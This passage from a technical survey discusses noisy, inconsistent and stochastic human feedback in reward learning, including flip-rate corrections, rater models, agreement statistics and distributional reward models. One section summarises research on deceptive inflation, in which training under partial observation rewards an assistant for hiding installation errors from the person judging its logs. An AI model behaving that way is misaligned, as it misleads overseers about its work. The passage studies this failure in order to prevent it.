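The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that raters make some errors, mostly when comparing trajectories with similar returns. If it describes these errors correctly, their main effect is to increase the number of comparisons needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 Bradley–Terry answers, of which 33.6% differed from the error-free answer. The scaling trend found with error-free labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons.

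Pressing the wrong button is a different kind of error, because it is just as likely when one trajectory is obviously better. If this flips a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers, the recorded probability of preferring $\tau_1$ is

$$\tilde P=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)$$

where $g$ is the true difference in return. Suppose A is better than B by 2, and B is better than C by 2, so A is better than C by 4. With a flip rate of 10%, a learner that knows nothing about the flips sees the following:

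| Pair | True gap | True probability | Recorded probability | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 2.05 |

The order stays the same, as it does for any flip rate below one half. But the first two apparent gaps add up to about 2.83, while the third is about 2.05, so no Bradley–Terry reward function fits all three probabilities. If each comparison is made equally often, maximum likelihood gives gaps of about 1.21, 1.21 and 2.43.

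In this symmetric example, the fitted gaps keep their true proportions. Usually they don't, because flips shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. At a flip rate of 10%, no fitted gap can exceed 2.2, however large the true gap is. Suppose fast delivery is better than slow delivery by 1, and slow delivery is better than a ruined laptop by 4. A learner trained only on these two comparisons would fit gaps of 0.78 and 2.05. If the shortcut leads to either fast delivery or a ruined laptop, it is worth taking only when it succeeds more than 80% of the time. The fitted gaps lower that threshold to 73%, so a robot trained on them would take a shortcut that ruins the laptop 25% of the time.

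The flip rate can also vary between pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates labels that flip more often when the two options are close, and describes this as more realistic than a uniform rate. Such noise doesn't reverse the majority answer on any pair, provided that each pair's flip rate is below one half and is the same whichever answer the person gave. If answers flip more often in one direction, the majority can reverse. Suppose a short response has a reward 0.4 higher than a long one, so the person should prefer it 60% of the time. If 30% of the answers in favour of the short response are flipped, but none of those in favour of the long one, the short response's recorded share falls to 42% and the learner ranks the long response higher.

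### Correcting for flips

The most direct remedy is to use $\tilde P$ in the likelihood instead of $\sigma(g)$. With the correct flip rate, the learner recovers the gaps of 2, 2 and 4 exactly. It can also estimate the rate, since the three recorded probabilities give three equations for the two unknown gaps and the rate. This relies on the logistic link being correct. If people's choices follow some other curve, the learner may mistake the difference for flips.

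*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates a flip rate this way. It notes that the rate is identifiable only below one half, because a flip rate of 90% with reversed rewards predicts the same answers as a rate of 10% with the original rewards. The procedure fits the reward model on one part of the data and freezes it, then estimates the flip rate and re-estimates the scale of the rewards in the same step, using held-out comparisons. An estimate from the training data would be too low, because a flexible reward model has already fitted some of the flipped answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods for estimating label corruption can be brittle when reward models have many inputs.

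Another approach avoids the need to know the rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$, where $z$ is the predicted gap in favour of the recorded answer. With flips, the expected loss becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K$$

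Suppose a loss is symmetric, meaning that its values at $z$ and $-z$ add up to a constant, where $z$ is the predicted reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. If labels are flipped at a uniform rate below one half, the expected loss is the original loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same reward functions minimise it. However, training with a symmetric loss discards information about how much better one option is than another. For example, the expected value of the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^z)$, for a single pair keeps falling as the predicted gap in favour of the better option grows, whether people choose that option 60% or 90% of the time.

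Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward function that ranks responses correctly is still enough to improve on the starting policy. Their proof covers choosing a single response, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It does not show that the resulting policy is the best, or cover a robot whose actions have uncertain outcomes.

They tested the losses on 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits, with larger digits earning more reward. They generated Bradley–Terry answers, flipped some of them, and measured how often the learned reward identified the larger digit in new pairs:

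| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The improvement was smaller for a language model with three billion parameters. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model trained with the sigmoid loss beat the reference responses in 82.1% of comparisons on one dataset and 60.7% on another, against 79.6% and 55.5% with ordinary DPO. A version of DPO that used the true flip rate did no better than ordinary DPO, at 79.7% and 55.2%, so knowing the rate doesn't guarantee better results.

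All of these flips were uniform, as the theory requires. Nishimori and colleagues also allow different flip rates depending on whether the first or second response is better, but both rates must be below one half. That excludes one of their motivating examples, an annotator who always prefers the output of a newer model. They acknowledge that real errors are more common when the two responses are similar, which their analysis does not cover.

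More precise fitting doesn't remove the distortion. The method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the random error in a reward model when the assumed preference model is wrong, but with unlimited data it arrives at the same parameters as ordinary training. In the example with 10% flips, it would still end up with gaps of 1.21, 1.21 and 2.43.

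### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer reduces errors if the errors are independent and the person is usually right. With a 10% error rate, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if two trajectories are so close that the person picks the better one only 55% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 57% of the time. The extra questions might be more useful on other pairs.

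Keeping all three answers is better than storing only the majority. Majority answers look more like those of someone who never errs, so they hide how much better one option is than the other. Repeated ratings give a better estimate of a clip's average rating, but that doesn't help when the averages themselves are in the wrong order, as with the missed grasp.

### Modelling each rater separately

People also use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected experts' judgements of aesthetic quality, and annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The share of each annotator's scores at the top or bottom of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Applying one set of thresholds to everyone's ratings creates contradictions even if everyone agrees on the order. Separate thresholds for each person solve this, and R4 needs no thresholds if every draw comes from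 one person's ratings. Both solutions assume that each person's standards stay fixed.

For comparisons, the learner can estimate how far to trust each person. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, model the probability that person $k$ prefers $\tau_1$ as

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2))\big)$$

where $G$ is the return under a reward function that everyone shares. A large positive $\alpha_k$ describes a reliable person, a value near zero describes someone who answers at random, and a negative value describes someone who consistently answers the wrong way round. The learner estimates $\alpha_k$ together with the reward, and the raters don't need to judge the same pairs.

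Reversing the sign of the reward and of every $\alpha_k$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data alone therefore can't show whether the majority or the minority is reliable, so the method has to assume the majority is. In simulations where the majority was reliable, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time.

The assumption that raters share a reward is more of a concern with real people. If two raters want the robot to be fast and a third wants it to be careful, the learner may assign the third a negative $\alpha_k$ and then treat that person's careful choices as evidence for speed.

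Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each person a separate reward function instead:

$$r_i^*(\tau)=\langle\psi^*(\varphi(\tau)),\theta_i^*\rangle$$

Here $\varphi$ turns a trajectory into a list of features, $\psi^*$ condenses them into a shorter list that everyone shares, and $\theta_i^*$ contains person $i$'s weights. Realisability now has to hold for every person. In the guarantee, everyone's comparisons improve the estimate of the shared features, but the estimate of each person's weights depends mainly on that person's own answers. This approach suits people who disagree consistently and answer many questions. If everyone will use the same robot, the developer still has to decide how to combine their reward functions.

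In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) give each response a random score and average the Bradley–Terry probability over the score's possible values, which lets the model represent ambiguous preferences. But a person whose judgement varies can give the same answers even if the reward is fixed, so a good fit doesn't show whether the reward is random.

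### A budget for imperfect answers

A researcher who can't describe the errors may still be able to bound their total size. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that produces one trajectory in each of $K$ rounds, which $M$ raters compare with a trajectory from a fixed reference policy. Each rater's probability of preferring the new trajectory may differ from the ideal probability, but these differences must add up to at most $\omega$ per rater over all rounds.

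They measure performance by regret, which is the total shortfall in the probability of beating the reference policy, compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret is at most

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$$

No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Treating the answers as unbiased can lead to a loss of $\omega\sqrt K$, up to a maximum of $K$. With $K = 10{,}000$ rounds, four raters and a budget of $\omega = 50$, these expressions give 100 for the paper's algorithm and 5,000 for the method that ignores the bias. More raters reduce the first term in the algorithm's expression but not the second, because they may all share a bias.

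A fixed budget suits errors that are rare or fade over time, but not a constant flip rate. With a true gap of 2, a flip rate of 10% changes the probability by about 0.076 each round, so $\omega$ reaches 762 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. The bound then allows an average shortfall of 0.076 per round, however long training continues. The learner also has to know the link function, as in most of these methods.

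### R4 with human ratings

Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 in their study of eight participants, who used between 4 and 12 rating classes. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a robot arm that has to reach a target and stay there, and six rated Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. For each person and task, Kharyal and colleagues sampled 100 ratings, trained five reward models, and trained a new agent on each one. They scored the agents by the simulator's own reward:

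| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, cross-entropy | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.0047 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.0055 |

R4 also learned significantly faster on both tasks. The test for Reacher is consistent with five results per method, but seven people rated that task, so it is unclear what counted as one result. The differences are large enough that R4's advantage is probably real.

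On Reacher, R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues see this as evidence that R4 is robust to the variability of human feedback. It could also mean that these ratings contained few harmful errors, since participants practised first, could replay a clip as often as they liked, and could skip any clip they were unsure about.

The results can't show how much of the variation was error. Raters may have given different ratings to clips with similar simulator returns because they were inconsistent, or because $r^*$ differs from the simulator's reward. The second explanation is plausible because the instructions for Reacher told raters to prefer slow, controlled movements and described several levels of success in staying near the target. A rater who followed these instructions perfectly could still give ratings that didn't match the simulator's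 reward.

Participants saw up to 159 Reacher clips, but training used only 100 ratings from each person. Researchers could test how well a reward model predicts the remaining published ratings from the recorded states and actions. If it predicted them better than the simulator's return does, that would be evidence of a stable preference that the simulator's reward doesn't capture. If several people's ratings of the same clip differed from the simulator's return in the same way, that would also suggest a shared preference, though it might have come from the instructions. Neither test would explain the ratings that remained unpredictable, which could be errors or could reflect something that the reward model can't represent. Repeated ratings of the same clips would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Kharyal and colleagues don't report collecting any.

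### How often raters agree with each other

Recent datasets show substantial disagreement between people. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skills in language models, three annotators each chose one of four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, and all three differed on 8.3%. Two annotators picked at random would therefore agree about 57% of the time. *SocialArena* calls this a high level of consistency because it is well above what uniform guessing would produce, but the two would still disagree about 43% of the time.

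Agreement was similar in *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in conversations. Its three raters agreed on 57.6% of pairwise choices on average, with only two possible answers. To correct for chance, researchers often use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each person kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23 in *AttuneBench*.

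Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0 because chance agreement was also 99.5%.

The type of question affects how noisy the judgements are too. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' rankings agreed more when they compared items than when they scored them one at a time. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), people either gave a robot a general score or estimated its progress towards finishing a task. For failed attempts, the general scores had a standard deviation of 28.3 across participants, compared with 15.6 for the progress estimates. But progress estimates leave out things people care about, such as whether the robot moves clumsily, so they aren't necessarily better.

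### How often people agree with themselves

Disagreement between raters may come from errors or from different preferences. A person's disagreement with their own earlier answer is better evidence of error, although preferences can also change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot responses to their own questions, one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same comparisons again, without seeing their earlier answers:

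| Original answer | Chose the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If every answer is independently wrong with probability $e$, a person asked twice gives the same answer with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. An agreement rate of 68% then implies that 20% of the answers are wrong. The true error rate may be lower, because the scale included "about the same", and switching to it the second time counted as a change. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the agreement rate would run from about 57% to 79% even if the comparisons were independent. The difference between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance.

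Self-agreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be. If people who judge the same pair twice choose the same response 68% of the time, and there are no ties, no model can predict their individual answers with more than 80% accuracy. The limit is lower if some pairs are much harder to judge than others. A model with 75% accuracy may therefore be close to the best possible.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items, each pair rated by a single person. In 19.9% of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. They also analysed 44 cases with exactly identical items, but chose them because the scores differed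 by at least 15 points, so those cases show that people can be very inconsistent, but not how often they are.

They also question whether these answers are noisy measurements of a real preference. Someone may have no opinion about a greeting and give a number only because the task requires one. In that case $r^*$ may not exist, and no estimate of a flip rate can recover it.

The inconsistencies weren't balanced, either. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the more inconsistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the remaining verdicts are more accurate. The scale itself may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

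### Testing a dataset with repeats

Researchers can measure the noise in their data by showing people some trajectories twice. The repeats should be a random sample of the whole dataset, because choosing trajectories that already look suspicious would exaggerate the error rate. Waiting a few days before the repeat makes people less likely to remember their first answer. For comparisons, swapping left and right in half of the repeats also shows whether someone favours one side.

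If people agree with themselves about 80% of the time, 250 repeated judgements measure that rate to within five percentage points, but 20 measure it only to within about 18. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asks people to choose suitable actions for a robot, had every participant judge the same 20 scenarios again and weighted each person's answers by their consistency. Twenty scenarios give a rough measure of one person's consistency, though each scenario contains several possible actions. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) cites guidance that researchers should report confidence intervals, missing answers and how common each label is, along with the agreement rate.

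When someone rates the same clip more than once, the size of the changes matters as well as their number. Changes of one class are the kind of error that R4 handled well in simulation. Jumps between the bottom and top classes are a warning that the average ratings may be in the wrong order. Someone who rates the fast robot 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise would jump between the two on 48% of repeats. Detecting these jumps takes far fewer ratings than measuring the clip's average to within 0.2, which would take nearly 100. But even unlimited repeats wouldn't show which of the two ratings was correct.

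Repeated comparisons also help separate errors from differences between people. Suppose two people each give the same answer on 82% of repeated comparisons, which corresponds to an error rate of 10%. If they had the same preferences and made independent errors, they would also agree with each other 82% of the time. If they agree only 66% of the time, their underlying preferences differ on about a quarter of the pairs. A separate reward function for each person then makes more sense than a higher flip rate.

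The same reasoning applies to the human study of R4. If a participant rated two clips differently despite similar simulator returns, and did so again a week later, the difference would probably reflect a preference. If the difference disappeared or reversed, it would more likely be an error. But someone who thinks "good" means "fast" may give the same ratings every time, so consistency doesn't show that participants understood the question, and the researcher also has to ask them what they were judging.

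## What to do when the reward is random

Correcting for errors won't help when identical logs should get different ratings, as with the hot and cold coffee, because the reward is then random, or stochastic.

How much randomness in the reward matters depends on the kind of judgement people give and on what the developer wants. Suppose a robot can make two kinds of attempt. Attempt A uses the main corridor and always has a return of 1. Attempt B goes to a side door. Nine times in ten the door is locked and the return is 0. One time in ten it is open, the robot reaches a large meeting in time, and the return is 20. B's average return is 2, so a developer who wants the highest expected return should prefer B.

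### Outcomes missing from the record

If the log shows whether the door opened, B's two outcomes are different trajectories, and the reward model can score them 0 and 20. If the log ends at the door, the two runs look identical and the reward model has to give them the same score.

Adding the missing outcome to the record restores the deterministic reward, because the return was random only when that outcome was left out.

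A clip can accidentally cut off the outcome of its last action, and a reward that depends only on one state and one action can't reflect that outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward on the state, the action and the next state, which includes the action's immediate result.

The reward model needs the outcome as an input every time it scores a run, both in the original study and during training, but the policy doesn't, since it acts before the outcome exists. If the developer measured the coffee's temperature only in the study, they can estimate how likely each temperature is in later runs and average the reward over those possibilities. Feeding the average temperature into the reward model would be a mistake, because someone who likes coffee either hot or iced may dislike it lukewarm.

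Even with a complete record, comparisons alone may not reveal B's average return. Someone who answers according to the Bradley–Terry model prefers a return of 1 to a return of 20 only about once in 180 million comparisons, which is too rare for us to measure the gap.

### A designer's uncertainty about a fixed reward

Some papers treat $r^*$ as a random variable for an unrelated reason. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that people could write down their own preferences given enough time. A designer who hasn't yet done this doesn't know which reward function is right, and the paper describes this "specification uncertainty" with a probability distribution over $r^*$.

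Here the reward function is drawn at random once and applies to every trajectory, whereas a stochastic reward is drawn again on every run. A designer who thinks B is worth 0 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1 also gives it an average of 2. Before collecting any human judgments, that designer should treat B exactly as if its return varied from run to run. Marklund and colleagues likewise define performance as an average over $r^*$.

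People's judgements differ between the two cases. If B has one fixed return, a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks A either 73% of the time or almost never, and the learner can tell which from enough answers. If B's return varies, people who see what happened pick A about 66% of the time, and the variation remains however much data the learner collects. "The reward is random" can therefore mean either case. An author who means specification uncertainty can keep the deterministic-reward assumption, but should say that one draw of $r^*$ underlies the whole dataset.

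### When averaging is harmless

Under conditional-mean realisability, fitting numerical scores by squared error recovers the average reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a version of this for a utility $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the option and $z$ is something the reward model never receives. With unlimited data, the learner therefore predicts 1 for A and 2 for B, which is the right order.

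Rare outcomes are a problem when data is limited. B's returns have a standard deviation of 6, so estimating their average with a standard error of 0.5 takes 144 runs. If B is run ten times, there is a 35% chance that the door never opens.

The rating scale also has to go high enough. If it stops at 10, people give the open door a 10, so B's average score falls to 1 and the two attempts tie.

### When averaging changes the answer

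The average stops being enough, as before, when people compare the returns that occurred. Under the logistic link, the probability that A wins is

$$0.9\,\sigma(1-0)+0.1\,\sigma(1-20)\approx 0.66$$

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these answers scores A higher than B by $\log(0.658/0.342)\approx 0.65$, although B's average return is higher by 1. The policy trained on this reward model goes down the corridor every time.

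Ratings fail in the same way. On a three-class scale with cuts at 0.5 and 5, an error-free person always gives A a 1, but gives B a 0 nine times in ten and a 2 otherwise. B's mean rating is therefore 0.2, and a method that orders clips by average rating puts A first.

The common cause is that people's answers are a nonlinear function of the return. For such a function $f$, the average of the function generally differs from the function of the average:

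$$\mathbb E[f(G^*)]\ne f\big(\mathbb E[G^*]\big)$$

When the door opens, B is better than A by 19, but this counts as only one answer in B's favour. On the rating scale, a return of 20 gets a rating of 2, the same as a return of 5.

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) studies systems that show a user two options, such as two rankings of search results, and learn only which one the user chose. Each option has a random utility between 0 and 1. If the utilities on one occasion are $u$ and $v$, the user picks the first option with probability $(1+u-v)/2$. Because this formula is linear, the randomness averages out, and the overall probability of picking the first option depends only on the two average utilities.

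Dividing the robot's returns by 20 brings them into this range. A is then worth 0.05 and B averages 0.1, so the person picks A 47.5% of the time, and a learner that uses the same link recovers the correct gap between them. But this is an odd model of the person, because someone who sees B fail at the locked door would pick A only 52.5% of the time.

The logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, so it does little damage when all differences in return are small. The damage grows as people get better at telling outcomes apart:

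| How people compare the outcomes | A wins | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all returns divided by 20 | 48.9% | −0.04 |
| Bradley–Terry, returns as given | 65.8% | 0.65 |
| Without error | 90% | 2.20 |

In the first row, the correct lead is −0.05, so the fit is close. More careful raters push the reward model further towards the wrong attempt here, although they usually improve a dataset.

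Comparisons of realised outcomes play down rare disasters as much as rare successes, so the distortion isn't a form of caution either. Suppose another attempt returns 2 nine times in ten and −18 otherwise, for an average of 0. People who compare realised outcomes prefer it to A about 66% of the time, because a disaster also counts as only one answer.

### Judging the attempt instead of the outcome

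The result reverses if people judge B by its average value. Someone who follows the Bradley–Terry model then picks A with probability $\sigma(1-2)$, about 27%, and the fitted reward correctly puts B ahead by 1. On the three-class scale, both attempts get a rating of 1 because their values, 1 and 2, lie between the same cuts, so the difference between them is lost.

The dataset looks the same either way, so the author has to say which of these the rater does. *SP3O* (2026) models a mixture. Like the people in Marklund and Van Roy's model, its rater adds the expected future return to the rewards within a clip. The rater therefore averages over chance events after the clip ends before comparing clips, but judges chance events within the clip by how they turned out. Under this model, a developer could get people to judge B's odds by ending the clip at the door, provided they know how often the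 door is open.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question changes how people treat chance. In their delivery game, a vehicle could enter a tunnel that moved it to another tunnel at random. Entering was a good bet far from the goal and a bad one near it. Three groups of ten people compared paths, and each group answered one of these questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
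- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"
- "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

The researchers hoped that the second wording would make people judge decisions regardless of luck, and that the third would make them consider where the vehicle ended up. Neither wording moved answers significantly towards its target, but the third moved them significantly towards judging decisions instead. The rewards learned from answers to the third wording led to near-optimal policies more often than those from the neutral question, while the second wording gave mixed results. The groups were too small to justify recommending a particular question, but the unintended effect is a good reason to test the wording before a large study.

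Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions. In a lottery, comparing outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, while comparing decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. For the robot, comparing outcomes would give the order 0, 1, 20, and judging the decision would show whether a 10% chance of the open door is good enough. As with the regret model of Knox and colleagues, this works only if people can tell which decision is better.

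### Raters who see less than the learner

The rater can also be the one with missing information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a person who sees only part of what happened, while the learner has the full sequence of states. From an observation $o$, the person forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced it, and compares expected returns under that belief:

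$$P(o_1\succ o_2)=\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb E[G^*(\tau)\mid o_1]-\mathbb E[G^*(\tau)\mid o_2]\big)\Big)$$

The constant $\beta$ describes how reliable the person is. The link function is applied to the averages, so the answers reflect them without distortion, but they are averages under the person's beliefs. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, a learner that ignores the problem recovers how good each trajectory looks to the person, up to a constant.

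A person who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would still value that policy correctly on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so a person's accurate beliefs about an early version may not hold for a later one.

In their main example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. When the log is empty, the person judging it can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If a visible failure is worth −3, a hidden one −5, and not trying 0, someone who thinks the two explanations equally likely values an empty log at −2.5. That is better than a visible failure, so training favours hiding errors. Training would discourage hiding them only if the person thought a hidden failure more than 60% likely.

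Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the truly best policy, and the person overestimates it by more on average. In the other failure, overjustification, the policy gives up real value so that the person underestimates it less. For example, to show that an installation worked, an assistant might print long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best but isn't, it shows at least one of these failures compared with any policy that is truly best but doesn't look it. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

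A learner that knows the person's beliefs can search for returns whose averages match the answers. In four small simulated tests, this learner found the best policy three times, and ordinary learning never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the answers in that test did not fully determine the returns.

In the robot example, if the person never learns whether the door opened and values every run of B at 2, then returns of 0 and 20 fit the answers, but so do 1 and 11, or 2 and 2. This ambiguity is harmless while the odds stay fixed, but it matters if the robot can change them, for example by checking the building's timetable first, because the value of doing so depends on the gap between the two outcomes.

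Because people don't really hold beliefs about entire sequences of states, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a belief as a list of features, with a number for how strongly the person thinks each one is present. The return is a weighted sum of the true feature strengths, and the person's judgement is the same sum using the believed strengths. If the beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur, the judgements determine the return function completely. For the robot, judgements of one clip where the person is sure the door opened and one where they are sure it stayed shut would distinguish a return of 20 from a return of 0.

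This work is theoretical. Nobody can list the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré propose building a substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. They leave testing this proposal to others.

Sometimes the learner doesn't see the true state either and has to estimate it from a learned model of the environment. Zolnouri and Cayci's error bound has separate terms for the limited number of comparisons and for mistakes in that model, so collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first term.

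Their bound also requires the influence of the environment's past states to fade quickly. If coffee has a 10% chance of cooling at each step and almost never reheats, then by their formula this requirement holds only if the robot's observations give almost no information about the temperature. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so the estimates may still be good in practice when it fails, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

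### Hidden context in preference data

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the temperature of the coffee, the rater's identity and passing moods, and the instructions they received. In this framework, each judgement is deterministic once the context $z$ is fixed, and the answers vary because $z$ varies.

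They prove that a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data, in which every pair appears equally often, puts the options in order of their Borda count. This is the average probability of being preferred to the options in the dataset:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of options, and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival they beat.

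When the reward is random, the learned order of A and B can depend on what else is in the dataset. Error-free raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, so with only these two options, A ranks above B. If the dataset also includes nine options that are always worth 5, A loses to all of them, while B beats each one 10% of the time. Counting half a win for each option against itself, A's win probabilities add up to 1.4 and B's to 1.5, so B now ranks above A, even though raters still prefer A to B 90% of the time.

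Their simulation shows how large the effect can be. Each option has a position between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its position. An option at 0.8 or above is worth either twice its position or nothing, with equal probability, so its average worth is still its position. The Borda formula ranks the option at 0.9 level with the one at 0.4. In the simulation, ordinary preference learning produced rewards that closely matched the formula.

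Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons with hidden context. In the robot example, if the open door were worth 5 instead of 20, B's average would be 0.5 and A would be the better choice, but error-free comparisons of A and B would have exactly the same results.

The paper also proves that the learned order matches the averages if the variation around the average is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, under a mild further condition. The variation may be like this when a rater's attention wanders equally for every option, but not when the choice is between a safe option and a risky one, because only the risky one varies.

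The same mathematics applies when the hidden context is which person is giving the rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthier families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 10. Showing it gains 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. They point out that averaging is also risky, because it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences. The Borda count limits that weight, but it can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

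### Reward models that predict a distribution

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$ of a normal distribution. The other predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. In the normal version, the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

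$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve.

They tested both versions on a public dataset of conversations with a chatbot. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, and the reward model didn't receive the criterion. The researchers then took jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often it picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts:

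| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, lowest 1% point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, lowest 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution of scores made the reward models worse on jailbreaks until the researchers scored each response by the low end of its distribution. The two criteria conflicted on harmful answers, so the scores for those answers tended to be widely spread, and using the low end penalised that spread. The researchers tested only the reward models' preferences; they expected a chatbot trained on these models to behave accordingly, but did not train one.

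The distributions can also show that information is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the recorded response explains. For the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 with only the helpfulness data, 0.77 with only the harmlessness data and 0.53 with both. For the robot's true returns, with A and B equally common, $r^2$ would be about 0.01.

These models don't recover the average reward. Under the normal formula, A's mean must be above B's whenever A beats B more than half the time, whatever the standard deviations. The version with evenly spaced scores can represent a 90% chance of a low score and a 10% chance of a high one, but its loss depends only on which score is higher, so the designer sets the distance between the scores, and therefore the mean. A wide distribution is a good reason to inspect a response or be careful with it, but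 it is weak evidence about the response's average reward.

### Objectives that penalise bad luck

Some developers don't want the highest expected return. A common alternative is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of outcomes fall below. With $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR is the average return in the worst 10% of cases. A's CVaR is always 1. B's is 0 for $\alpha$ up to 0.9 and exceeds 1 only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.95. A cautious developer should therefore choose A.

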